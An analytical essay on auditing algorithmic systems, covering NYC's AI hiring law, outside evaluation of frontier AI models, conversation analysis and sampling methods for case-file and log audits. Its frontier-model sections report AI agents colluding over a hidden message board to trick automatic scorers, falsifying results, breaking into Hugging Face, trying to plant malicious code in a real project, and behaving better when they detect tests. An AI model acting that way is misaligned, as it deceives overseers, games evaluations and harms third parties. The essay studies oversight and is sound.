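The New York State Comptroller audited how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

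Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU. The comparison shows that DCWP missed faults in documents it had reviewed, but it cannot show how many employers used a covered tool and published nothing. Neither review established whether any company had treated applicants unfairly, because the reviewers were checking audits against the law's requirements.

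DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Applicants cannot tell which employers the law covers, so a shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers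 are obeying it.

The department has since changed its leadership and approach. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and the city has given DCWP more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and predicts tougher enforcement. Law firms and auditors profit when employers worry about compliance, so their forecasts call for some caution. But Levine has also said publicly that the city's AI strategy will emphasise enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

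In May 2026, city council member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within DCWP to take complaints about algorithms in hiring, housing and other areas, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The office would give applicants a clearer place to complain, but not a way to find out whether an employer had used a tool. In August, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still directed employers to the 2021 law and did not mention any amendment.

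### How a narrow audit becomes a broad claim

HireVue, which sells video interviews and other job assessments, voluntarily commissioned an audit before the law existed. HireVue and the auditor, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, agreed to limit the audit to one use of HireVue's products, ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers. In January 2021 HireVue announced the result, quoting a finding that its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias.

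Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argued in Fast Company that the audit did not support the conclusion that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. The audit had not covered the facial analysis and predictions of job performance that had drawn most of the criticism. HireVue had by then dropped facial analysis from new assessments, so leaving it out was defensible. But a job applicant who read only the announcement could easily have thought the auditors had examined whatever HireVue product an employer was using, when they could draw conclusions only about the products they had agreed to examine.

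Local Law 144 sets the minimum scope of an audit, but companies make broad claims about the results. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though sex or race was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The law sets no standard for passing. Some news coverage in 2023 encouraged this misunderstanding by reporting that companies would have to prove their software wasn't sexist or racist.

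### The case for a narrow test

A simple calculation has advantages when thousands of employers must carry it out. The auditor needs only counts of applicants and results, while a deeper examination would require access to code or case files. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm built to run the required tests. A broader audit would need more expert judgement and cost more, perhaps more than a small employer could afford.

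Local Law 144 also prevents omissions like the one in NIST's early face recognition tests, because it requires auditors to report results by sex and race. Despite the published audits' faults, Gerchick and colleagues were able to compare 116 sets of results from them, and about half contained a disparity large enough to examine further.

The law may also have led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement, as Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports. Whether this helped applicants depends on how recruiters treated them without the tools, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for decisions people make unaided.

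These are good reasons to keep the test narrow, but not to keep its present gaps. The city could require each employer's own figures alongside the pooled ones, and collect the audits in a public register so that employers couldn't quietly remove them. It could also require a second ratio for the applicants whom recruiters interviewed. In the first example, that ratio would show that something had gone wrong between the tool's recommendations and the interviews. To find out why the recruiters rejected 25 of the 30 women the tool had recommended, someone would still have to read the applications and question the recruiters.

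## Frontier AI models: from tests before release to evaluators inside the company

HireVue and its auditor agreed on which products the audit would cover, which limited what the auditor could conclude. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, negotiate similar terms with outside evaluators. People use these models to write software, get medical advice and operate computers, so an evaluator can't list every use in advance. Until 2026, nearly all outside evaluators either tested a model for a limited time before release or reviewed the company's written argument that the model was safe.

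### Tests before release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment by outsiders. Some evaluators run their own tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. Others review the company's methods. Specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and score how much it would help a novice.

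For the first kind, OpenAI provides early versions of a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards. It has also let several organisations read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer. This text can expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected a test.

In 2025, OpenAI used a methodological review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. It wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for biological or cyber attacks. Few outsiders could afford the large training experiments this required, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to examine its methods and results over several weeks. Some of their suggestions improved the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting the others. But the reviewers still relied on results that OpenAI had produced.

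Evaluators are often short of time. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, said it had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than with an earlier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR added that testing models' abilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risks. OpenAI's contracts, in excerpts it released in 2025, also required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

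### Reviews of a company's risk report

Anthropic writes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and asks METR to review them. For the first review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For a later review, about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work it was given, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

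In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

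A reviewer can therefore judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, and sometimes find mistakes in how the company presents it. But someone who saw only a summary of the survey could not have noticed the missing answer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They could test the report's reasoning about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), but could not compare its claims with records of what the models had done. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

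METR saw more when it reviewed another section of the same August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just short of a doubling and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That second conclusion would have been hard to reach from the public version alone.

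### Why general models widen the gap

The heart-attack model turns eight facts into one number, so analysts can test it on patients like those a hospital will treat. No comparable sample exists for a general model, because nobody knows the full range of tasks people will give it. Even with a good sample, if an evaluator runs 1,000 tasks and sees no harmful action, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. At that rate, a company whose customers run a million tasks a week would have about 3,000 harmful actions a week.

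Many people now use these models as agents, which take long series of actions with little supervision. An agent can run for days, and its later actions depend on what happened earlier. Agents can also affect one another. An evaluator who tests one agent for an hour learns little about what a thousand agents will do in a week if they find a way to communicate.

Companies also use their newest models internally before release, and may never release some of them. Tests tied to a release date miss this internal use. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead assessed four companies, each of which provided its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

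A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use if it picks up cues that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but recognises 9 out of 10 tests and always obeys the rules in those. An evaluator will see a violation in only 1 test in 1,000, a tenth of the true rate, and running more tests of the same kind will not correct the error.

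Records of real use largely avoid this problem if someone keeps them and an outsider can read them. Investigators had such records for two incidents in July 2026, although in both cases the agents were officially taking a test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's initial account, as described by The Decoder, the agents broke in to steal the test solutions. OpenAI then allowed two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. They worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted.

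OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the raw chain of thought, and arranged for them to talk with staff. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate environments, had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. The cheating led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of these agents joined.

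A test score shows whether an agent received credit for a task. It would not have shown that agents were working together, or that many were trying to get credit for tasks they hadn't completed. The transcripts also showed that the most common reason agents gave in their reasoning text for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some were looking for answers, which was OpenAI's first explanation, but they were not typical.

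Agents deliberately falsified some of the recorded results in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found that these were easily noticed trial runs, and saw no case in which an agent had altered the transcripts' underlying source. But an agent with enough access could do more damage to the evidence. A detective who leaves a face search out of a report also creates a gap in the evidence, but auditors of agents have the additional task of storing logs where the agents can't reach them.

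Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a standard pre-release assessment of Sol for deception and sabotage, dated 9 July, two days after the start of the period under investigation. Even if that assessment was thorough, it covered Sol and not the internal model responsible for most of the activity.

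The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. Nearly all the investigators' data came from 7 to 13 July. According to a later OpenAI presentation, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and the breach of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could therefore explain in detail what happened that week, but could not determine why OpenAI had failed to stop the behaviour earlier.

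### A cyber test that affected real people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, had an incident in the same month while testing how well agents could carry out cyberattacks, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The investigation found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

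AISI was in effect the deployer here, so it had the network data, the task settings and a copy of the scenario it could rerun. Cyber Daily reported that AISI staff had misconfigured the tasks, leaving no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. A score would presumably have recorded these attempts as failures and left out the people the agents had targeted. The testers had also wrongly assumed that models with safety training did not need explicit instructions to leave real people alone.

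*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, replayed the most serious case with Mythos 5. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. An evaluator who only asked the model about right and wrong could have concluded that it was safe.

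Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. The attack rate may have fallen because the models are safer, because they recognise the scenario, or both. Because AISI used permissive settings, the attack rates do not describe what ordinary users experience with the filters on. Measuring how often agents do something similar in real work would require records from the companies and customers who run them.

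After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the most serious ones. It wanted independent researchers to lead or at least review these investigations. That would be a large improvement, because outsiders now usually learn of an incident when the company announces it.

### The terms for evaluators inside the company

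In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. These embedded evaluators are meant to see how a company trains, tests and uses its models over a longer period than a normal evaluation allows.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Its six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team can publish without a company veto. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

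OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest. The second and third columns are based on information from Apollo Research and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

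| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuing; its first long assessment took eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts |
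| Right to publish | Publishes its risk assessments | Two public reports | One public report, under its own editorial control |
| What the company can keep out | Non-public information | Confidential information, and staff statements that it won't formally confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Non-public information, and every result on internal-only models |
| Veto over a whole report | No | Can't demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable | Has no general veto, but controls the two exclusions above |
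| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which confirmations OpenAI refused | Which access requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

These terms are better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which required OpenAI's approval for every publication. The last row is especially useful because readers can discount a conclusion if they know the evaluator couldn't examine something important.

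Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction. An internal model was responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack in July, so the public report will leave out that kind of model. Transluce will still give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them privately.

Apollo's agreement includes more of the company's everyday use of AI. One of the claims it will assess is that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer here, so it has both the model's design and the records of its use. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run, according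 to OpenAI's description in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The programme still gives assessors less access than employees have, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. Von Arx argued that interviews help outsiders discover what they've overlooked, which is hard if the company knows who is talking. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

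OpenAI also wants time to act on findings before they become public, which is one of the principles for assessors it published in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible when a report describes a security weakness that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify when the finding is only that the company monitored its models badly.

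### More access, more redaction

METR's longest assessment so far shows that an evaluator can learn a lot inside a company, though little of it may reach the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

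METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up their own work. This concern is real, particularly as Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, but a company could give the same reason for removing almost anything useful about how it trains models. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

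By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but the reviewers had seen only the risk report. An evaluator with deeper access will often have more to say that the company considers confidential, so the public may not be able to have both a well-informed evaluator and all the evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check the first one's conclusions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that evaluators' expertise and the ability to repeat tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

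Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that these ties would disqualify many of its staff under the rules for financial auditors, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access. The bank supervisors to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators also work inside the companies they oversee, but they have powers that the bank can't revoke.

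METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it can't be independent. METR said Anthropic's case in the February report was inadequate, disputed the company's judgement about its warning threshold, and disclosed the extent of the redactions. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not otherwise pay it. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

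Gyges is right about the lack of authority, though. Neither METR's candour nor its finances would help if Anthropic ended the arrangement. The criticism of staffing is also fair, since two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work. That may be enough to judge the speed of research, but not to check closely how thousands of agents behaved.

The same worries apply to OpenAI's assessors, and perhaps most to Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, so it may be more independent than the offer suggests. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer while the public learns little about them.

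### Auditors by the end of December

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies had made the underlying commitments in September in a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

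The first auditors may therefore have to agree on their work before they know which standards apply. The companies could also count people they already work with toward the pledge. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to use independent auditors "or evaluators", and OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of meeting the same commitments, according to Mowshowitz. The December deadline may change very little for these two companies, but it could matter more at the others if it brings in outsiders who would otherwise have no access.

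The usefulness of these audits will depend largely on whether auditors examine records of what models did or only the company's procedures. An audit of internal controls could confirm that a company has a monitoring team and a written incident plan. To learn whether the team would have noticed 1,200 agents using a message board, the auditor would have to examine the alerts the team received and how it responded.

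### Analysing conversations in bulk

Embedded evaluators mostly study the company's own models and staff. Customers' use is harder to examine, partly because chatbot conversations can contain medical problems, business secrets and names. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's attempt to learn from these conversations without having staff read them.

Clio uses Claude to briefly describe features of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software then groups similar descriptions, and Claude gives each group a title and a summary that should leave out personal details. Clio discards groups that come from too few people, checks the summaries for private information, and arranges the remaining groups into broader categories. Analysts can see that many people asked for help with job applications, for example, without seeing anyone's CV.

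Anthropic used its tool Clio to group one million conversations with Claude by topic. The largest category, building websites and mobile apps, made up more than 10 per cent. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics were already known, Clio reproduced the distribution of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Clio can find patterns that a reviewer reading individual conversations would miss. It helped Anthropic identify a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation.

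Clio's privacy protections remove much of what someone investigating a single case would need. A rare but harmful use may not appear in the results because too few people share it. Because the labels depend on how Claude interprets each conversation, a user who lies about the purpose of a request may end up in a harmless group. Clio also can't track what people do with an answer after they leave the chat.

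Outside researchers can rebuild the method from the published description and try it on public collections of conversations. This would test the method but not Anthropic's figures, because only Anthropic has the conversations behind them. An embedded evaluator could check the figures by comparing a random sample of conversations with the labels Clio gave them, if the company and its privacy rules allowed it. The published scopes for Apollo's, Transluce's and METR's work at OpenAI cover training, testing and internal use, so they don't provide for such a check there.

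Even with that access, an evaluator would see only the part of a decision that passed through the chatbot. If a manager asked Claude to rank ten job applicants, the conversation might appear in Clio as one of thousands about recruitment. The evaluator might find the ranking in Anthropic's data, but would have to ask the employer whom the manager rejected and whether the manager had read the applications.

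## How individual uses can be audited: methods, sample sizes and limits

To learn how an organisation used AI in a particular case, someone has to read its files or watch its staff at work. Auditors in health insurance, policing and forensic science already use such methods, though mostly not to examine AI. They read samples of case files, search usage logs, slip test cases into ordinary work and observe staff.

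### Reading a sample of insurance denials

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, an alternative to the US government's own health insurance for older and disabled people. The government pays them a fixed amount per member, so they can make more money by refusing care, although they must cover everything that ordinary Medicare covers. In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked whether they met this requirement.

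Investigators listed all 282,830 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. From these they sampled 250 refusals to approve care in advance (prior authorisation denials) and 250 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. For each one they requested the complete file, including the medical records, the insurer's reason, the rule it cited, the record of how staff decided, and any appeal. They excluded 70 ineligible cases, such as duplicates, which left 430.

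Specialists in Medicare's coverage rules read every file and settled 268 cases without a doctor. Physicians read the other 162 to judge whether the patient had needed the service. A physician could uphold a denial alone, but one who thought the service was necessary had to discuss the case with a panel of three, which had to agree. This rule protects insurers from unfair criticism, but it probably also makes the error estimates a little low, since a panel seldom reconsidered denials that a single physician had upheld.

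The reviewers estimated that 13 per cent of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's rules, as did 18 per cent of the denied payment requests. The files also showed why requests had been wrongly denied. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, a limit that Medicare doesn't have. Another had programmed its system incorrectly, so certain claims never reached the staff who should have checked them. After HHS OIG asked about one such claim, worth $108, the insurer reported that the same fault might have affected 163 others.

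The same method would work for an insurer whose software recommends refusals, although the review was not about AI. The auditor would also need the software's recommendation, the version in use, the information it processed and how long the employee had the case open. If staff spent a few seconds on each case and almost never disagreed with the software, their sign-off was probably a formality. To check whether the software also wrongly approved requests, the auditor would need a sample of approvals, which HHS OIG did not draw.

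HHS OIG could not verify that insurers had given it every relevant document. It also found too few wrong denials to estimate how common each cause was. In some cases it could not decide whether a denial was allowed, because CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, had not explained how far insurers could add their own clinical criteria. CMS already reads samples of denials in its yearly audits, but it doesn't calculate an error rate from them.

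### How many cases to read

The 13 per cent figure comes from 247 files, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 8.9 to 19.3 per cent. For a simple random sample of n files in which a share p have a fault, the margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way for HHS OIG's sample. The actual interval is wider, at least partly because the investigators took relatively few files from the insurers with the most denials, to avoid overburdening them. Halving the margin takes four times as many files.

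HHS OIG used stratified sampling. It divided the cases into seven groups (strata) by the type of denial and the number each insurer had issued, then drew a separate random sample from each group. The two insurers with the most prior authorisation denials had issued 5,177 between them. Investigators read 50 of these, so each file represented about 104 denials, compared with about 21 for each file from the nine insurers with the fewest. The analysts weighted their results to account for these differences.

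Stratified sampling is most useful when the important cases are rare. Suppose a police force runs 100,000 face searches, 2,000 of which lead to an arrest. A simple random sample of 500 would contain only about ten of those arrests. The auditor could instead read 250 searches that led to an arrest and 250 that did not. If 25 of the arrest cases and 5 of the others contain a serious fault, the rates are 10 and 2 per cent. It would be wrong to report 30 faults in 500 cases, or 6 per cent, because arrests make up half the sample but only 2 per cent of all searches. The auditor has to weight each rate by the group's true share:

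overall rate = (0.02 × 10%) + (0.98 × 2%) = 2.16%

Sometimes the auditor first needs to know whether a serious misuse happens at all. If it occurs in a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs to reduce that probability to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of cases with the misuse | Cases needed | Reading time at half an hour each |
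|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 15,000 hours |

These sample sizes hardly depend on the total number of cases, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. An auditor needs about 299 files whether a hospital system has 50,000 alerts a year or a million. For a set as small as Miami's 186 arrests, it makes more sense to read every file.

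The formula is also valid only if reviewers recognise misuse whenever it appears in a file. If they notice only half of it, they need to check 598 files instead of 299. Finding one bad case in 299 gives little information about how common the problem is, because that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2 per cent.

### Searching the logs of a camera network

Usage logs are much quicker to check than case files because a computer can sort millions of entries. Police across the United States use roadside cameras from Flock Safety, whose software reads the licence plate of every passing vehicle. Three quarters of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, according to the ACLU of Oregon. When an officer runs a nationwide search, the search and the officer's stated reason appear in the logs of the forces that share their data. A journalist who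 gets one small town's log can therefore see searches by police in other states.

Reporters have used these logs to find thousands of searches with reasons such as "ICE" and "immigration". The digital rights group EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped terms for Romani people in hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Testing how accurately the cameras read plates would not have revealed this pattern. In a broader analysis of millions of searches, EFF found that police had also used the network for school residency and background checks.

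Logs have also helped expose personal misuse. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal group that opposes warrantless plate searches, says the case came to light after reporters noticed unusual patterns in the department's audit data. An auditor could find similar cases by checking the log for plates that one officer has looked up repeatedly.

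Misuse is harder to spot when it involves only a few searches. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that a Wisconsin officer pleaded not guilty to charges over five unauthorised searches, allegedly to track an ex-girlfriend. If five searches in a log of 20,000 were of this kind, an auditor choosing entries at random would have to examine about 9,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Targeted queries are better for finding rare misuse, but auditors also need random samples to estimate how common misuse is. They shouldn't calculate an overall rate from cases selected for looking suspicious.

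The bigger difficulty is that many entries contain almost no explanation. In a national log of 11.4 million searches over six months, about 14.5 per cent, or roughly 1.65 million, gave "investigation" as the only reason, according to the Wisconsin Examiner. Another 22,743 contained only dots. At one Wisconsin sheriff's department, officers entered the letter "f" as the reason 806 times. Most of these searches may have been proper, but an auditor can't tell from the log alone.

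A more detailed explanation may also be false. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* notes that officers sometimes give vague or inaccurate reasons to avoid detection. An officer following a former partner could enter the case number of a real burglary. To catch this, an auditor has to compare a random sample of entries with the case files, checking whether each officer was working on the case and whether the plate was connected to it.

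In Austin, Texas, police could use licence plate reader data for detentions and arrests only when the alleged offence was serious enough or was a hate or sex crime, according to the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader*. An auditor can check that rule far more easily if officers record a case number for each search than if they write only "investigation". Most officers entered a case number, although no rule required it. In an email quoted in The Austin Chronicle's *Emails Reveal Improper Use by APD of License Plate Reader Program*, a police official appeared to acknowledge improper use of the database and said the department was working with Flock to require a case number and a reason for every search.

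Access to the logs may be getting worse. The campaign website Have I Been Flocked reports that Flock has removed plates, free-text reasons and case numbers from audit logs that agencies could previously see. Removing plates protects drivers' privacy if someone publishes the log. But without the plate or the reason, an outsider can't identify repeated searches for one person or check whether a search was justified. Flock could instead replace each plate with a code, which would protect drivers and keep repeated searches visible.

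### Why missing records defeat any sample

Even a log with detailed reasons covers only the uses someone recorded. Suppose police make 10,000 searches and log 70 per cent of them, and that 2 per cent of the logged searches and 20 per cent of the unlogged ones are improper. An audit of the log alone could find at most 140 of the 740 improper searches.

| Searches | Number | Improper | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
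| Logged | 7,000 | 140 | 2% |
| Unlogged | 3,000 | 600 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 740 | 7.4% |

An auditor who reads every log entry and makes no mistakes will report 2 per cent, although the true rate is 7.4 per cent. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The difference between logged and unlogged searches is invented but plausible, because an officer who knows a search is improper has a reason to keep it out of the log. The UK inspection of face searches may have missed problems in the same way, because some records were missing.

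The auditor can still set limits on the true rate with an independent count of all uses. For example, the vendor's servers might show 10,000 searches when the police log contains 7,000. The overall rate would be 1.4 per cent if none of the unlogged searches were improper, and 31.4 per cent if all of them were. The auditor can't learn much about misuse from such a wide range, but it shows that missing records are the main problem. The auditor should next find out who made the 3,000 unlogged searches, rather than read more of the log.

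### Test cases that staff can't recognise

Case files and logs seldom contain the right answer. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for criminal cases in Texas, therefore creates test cases whose answers it already knows. Its quality division prepares imitation evidence and submits it through the normal channels, and the analysts don't know which cases are tests.

Most laboratories test their analysts openly. Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) pointed out that analysts who know they are being tested may take more care than usual. A hidden test also checks the rest of the process, such as how staff receive, label and report the evidence. Between 2015 and 2018 the Houston laboratory submitted 973 blind samples across its sections. Staff completed 901 and recognised only 51 of them as tests.

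An auditor testing the use of an AI risk score should include cases just above and just below the threshold. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes a program that also tested at a threshold. Of its 317 samples, 89 contained no alcohol and 228 contained one of five target concentrations, including 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the usual legal limit for driving in the United States. A small error at that level can change whether someone is guilty.

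*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 hidden test cases between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners made 570 determinations about whether the same gun had fired particular bullets or cartridge cases, and none was unsatisfactory. But when the correct answer was a definite match or a definite exclusion, they called 40.3 per cent of the comparisons inconclusive. A laboratory could have no wrong answers because its examiners are excellent or because they avoid difficult decisions, so auditors should always report the number of wrong answers together with the share of inconclusive ones.

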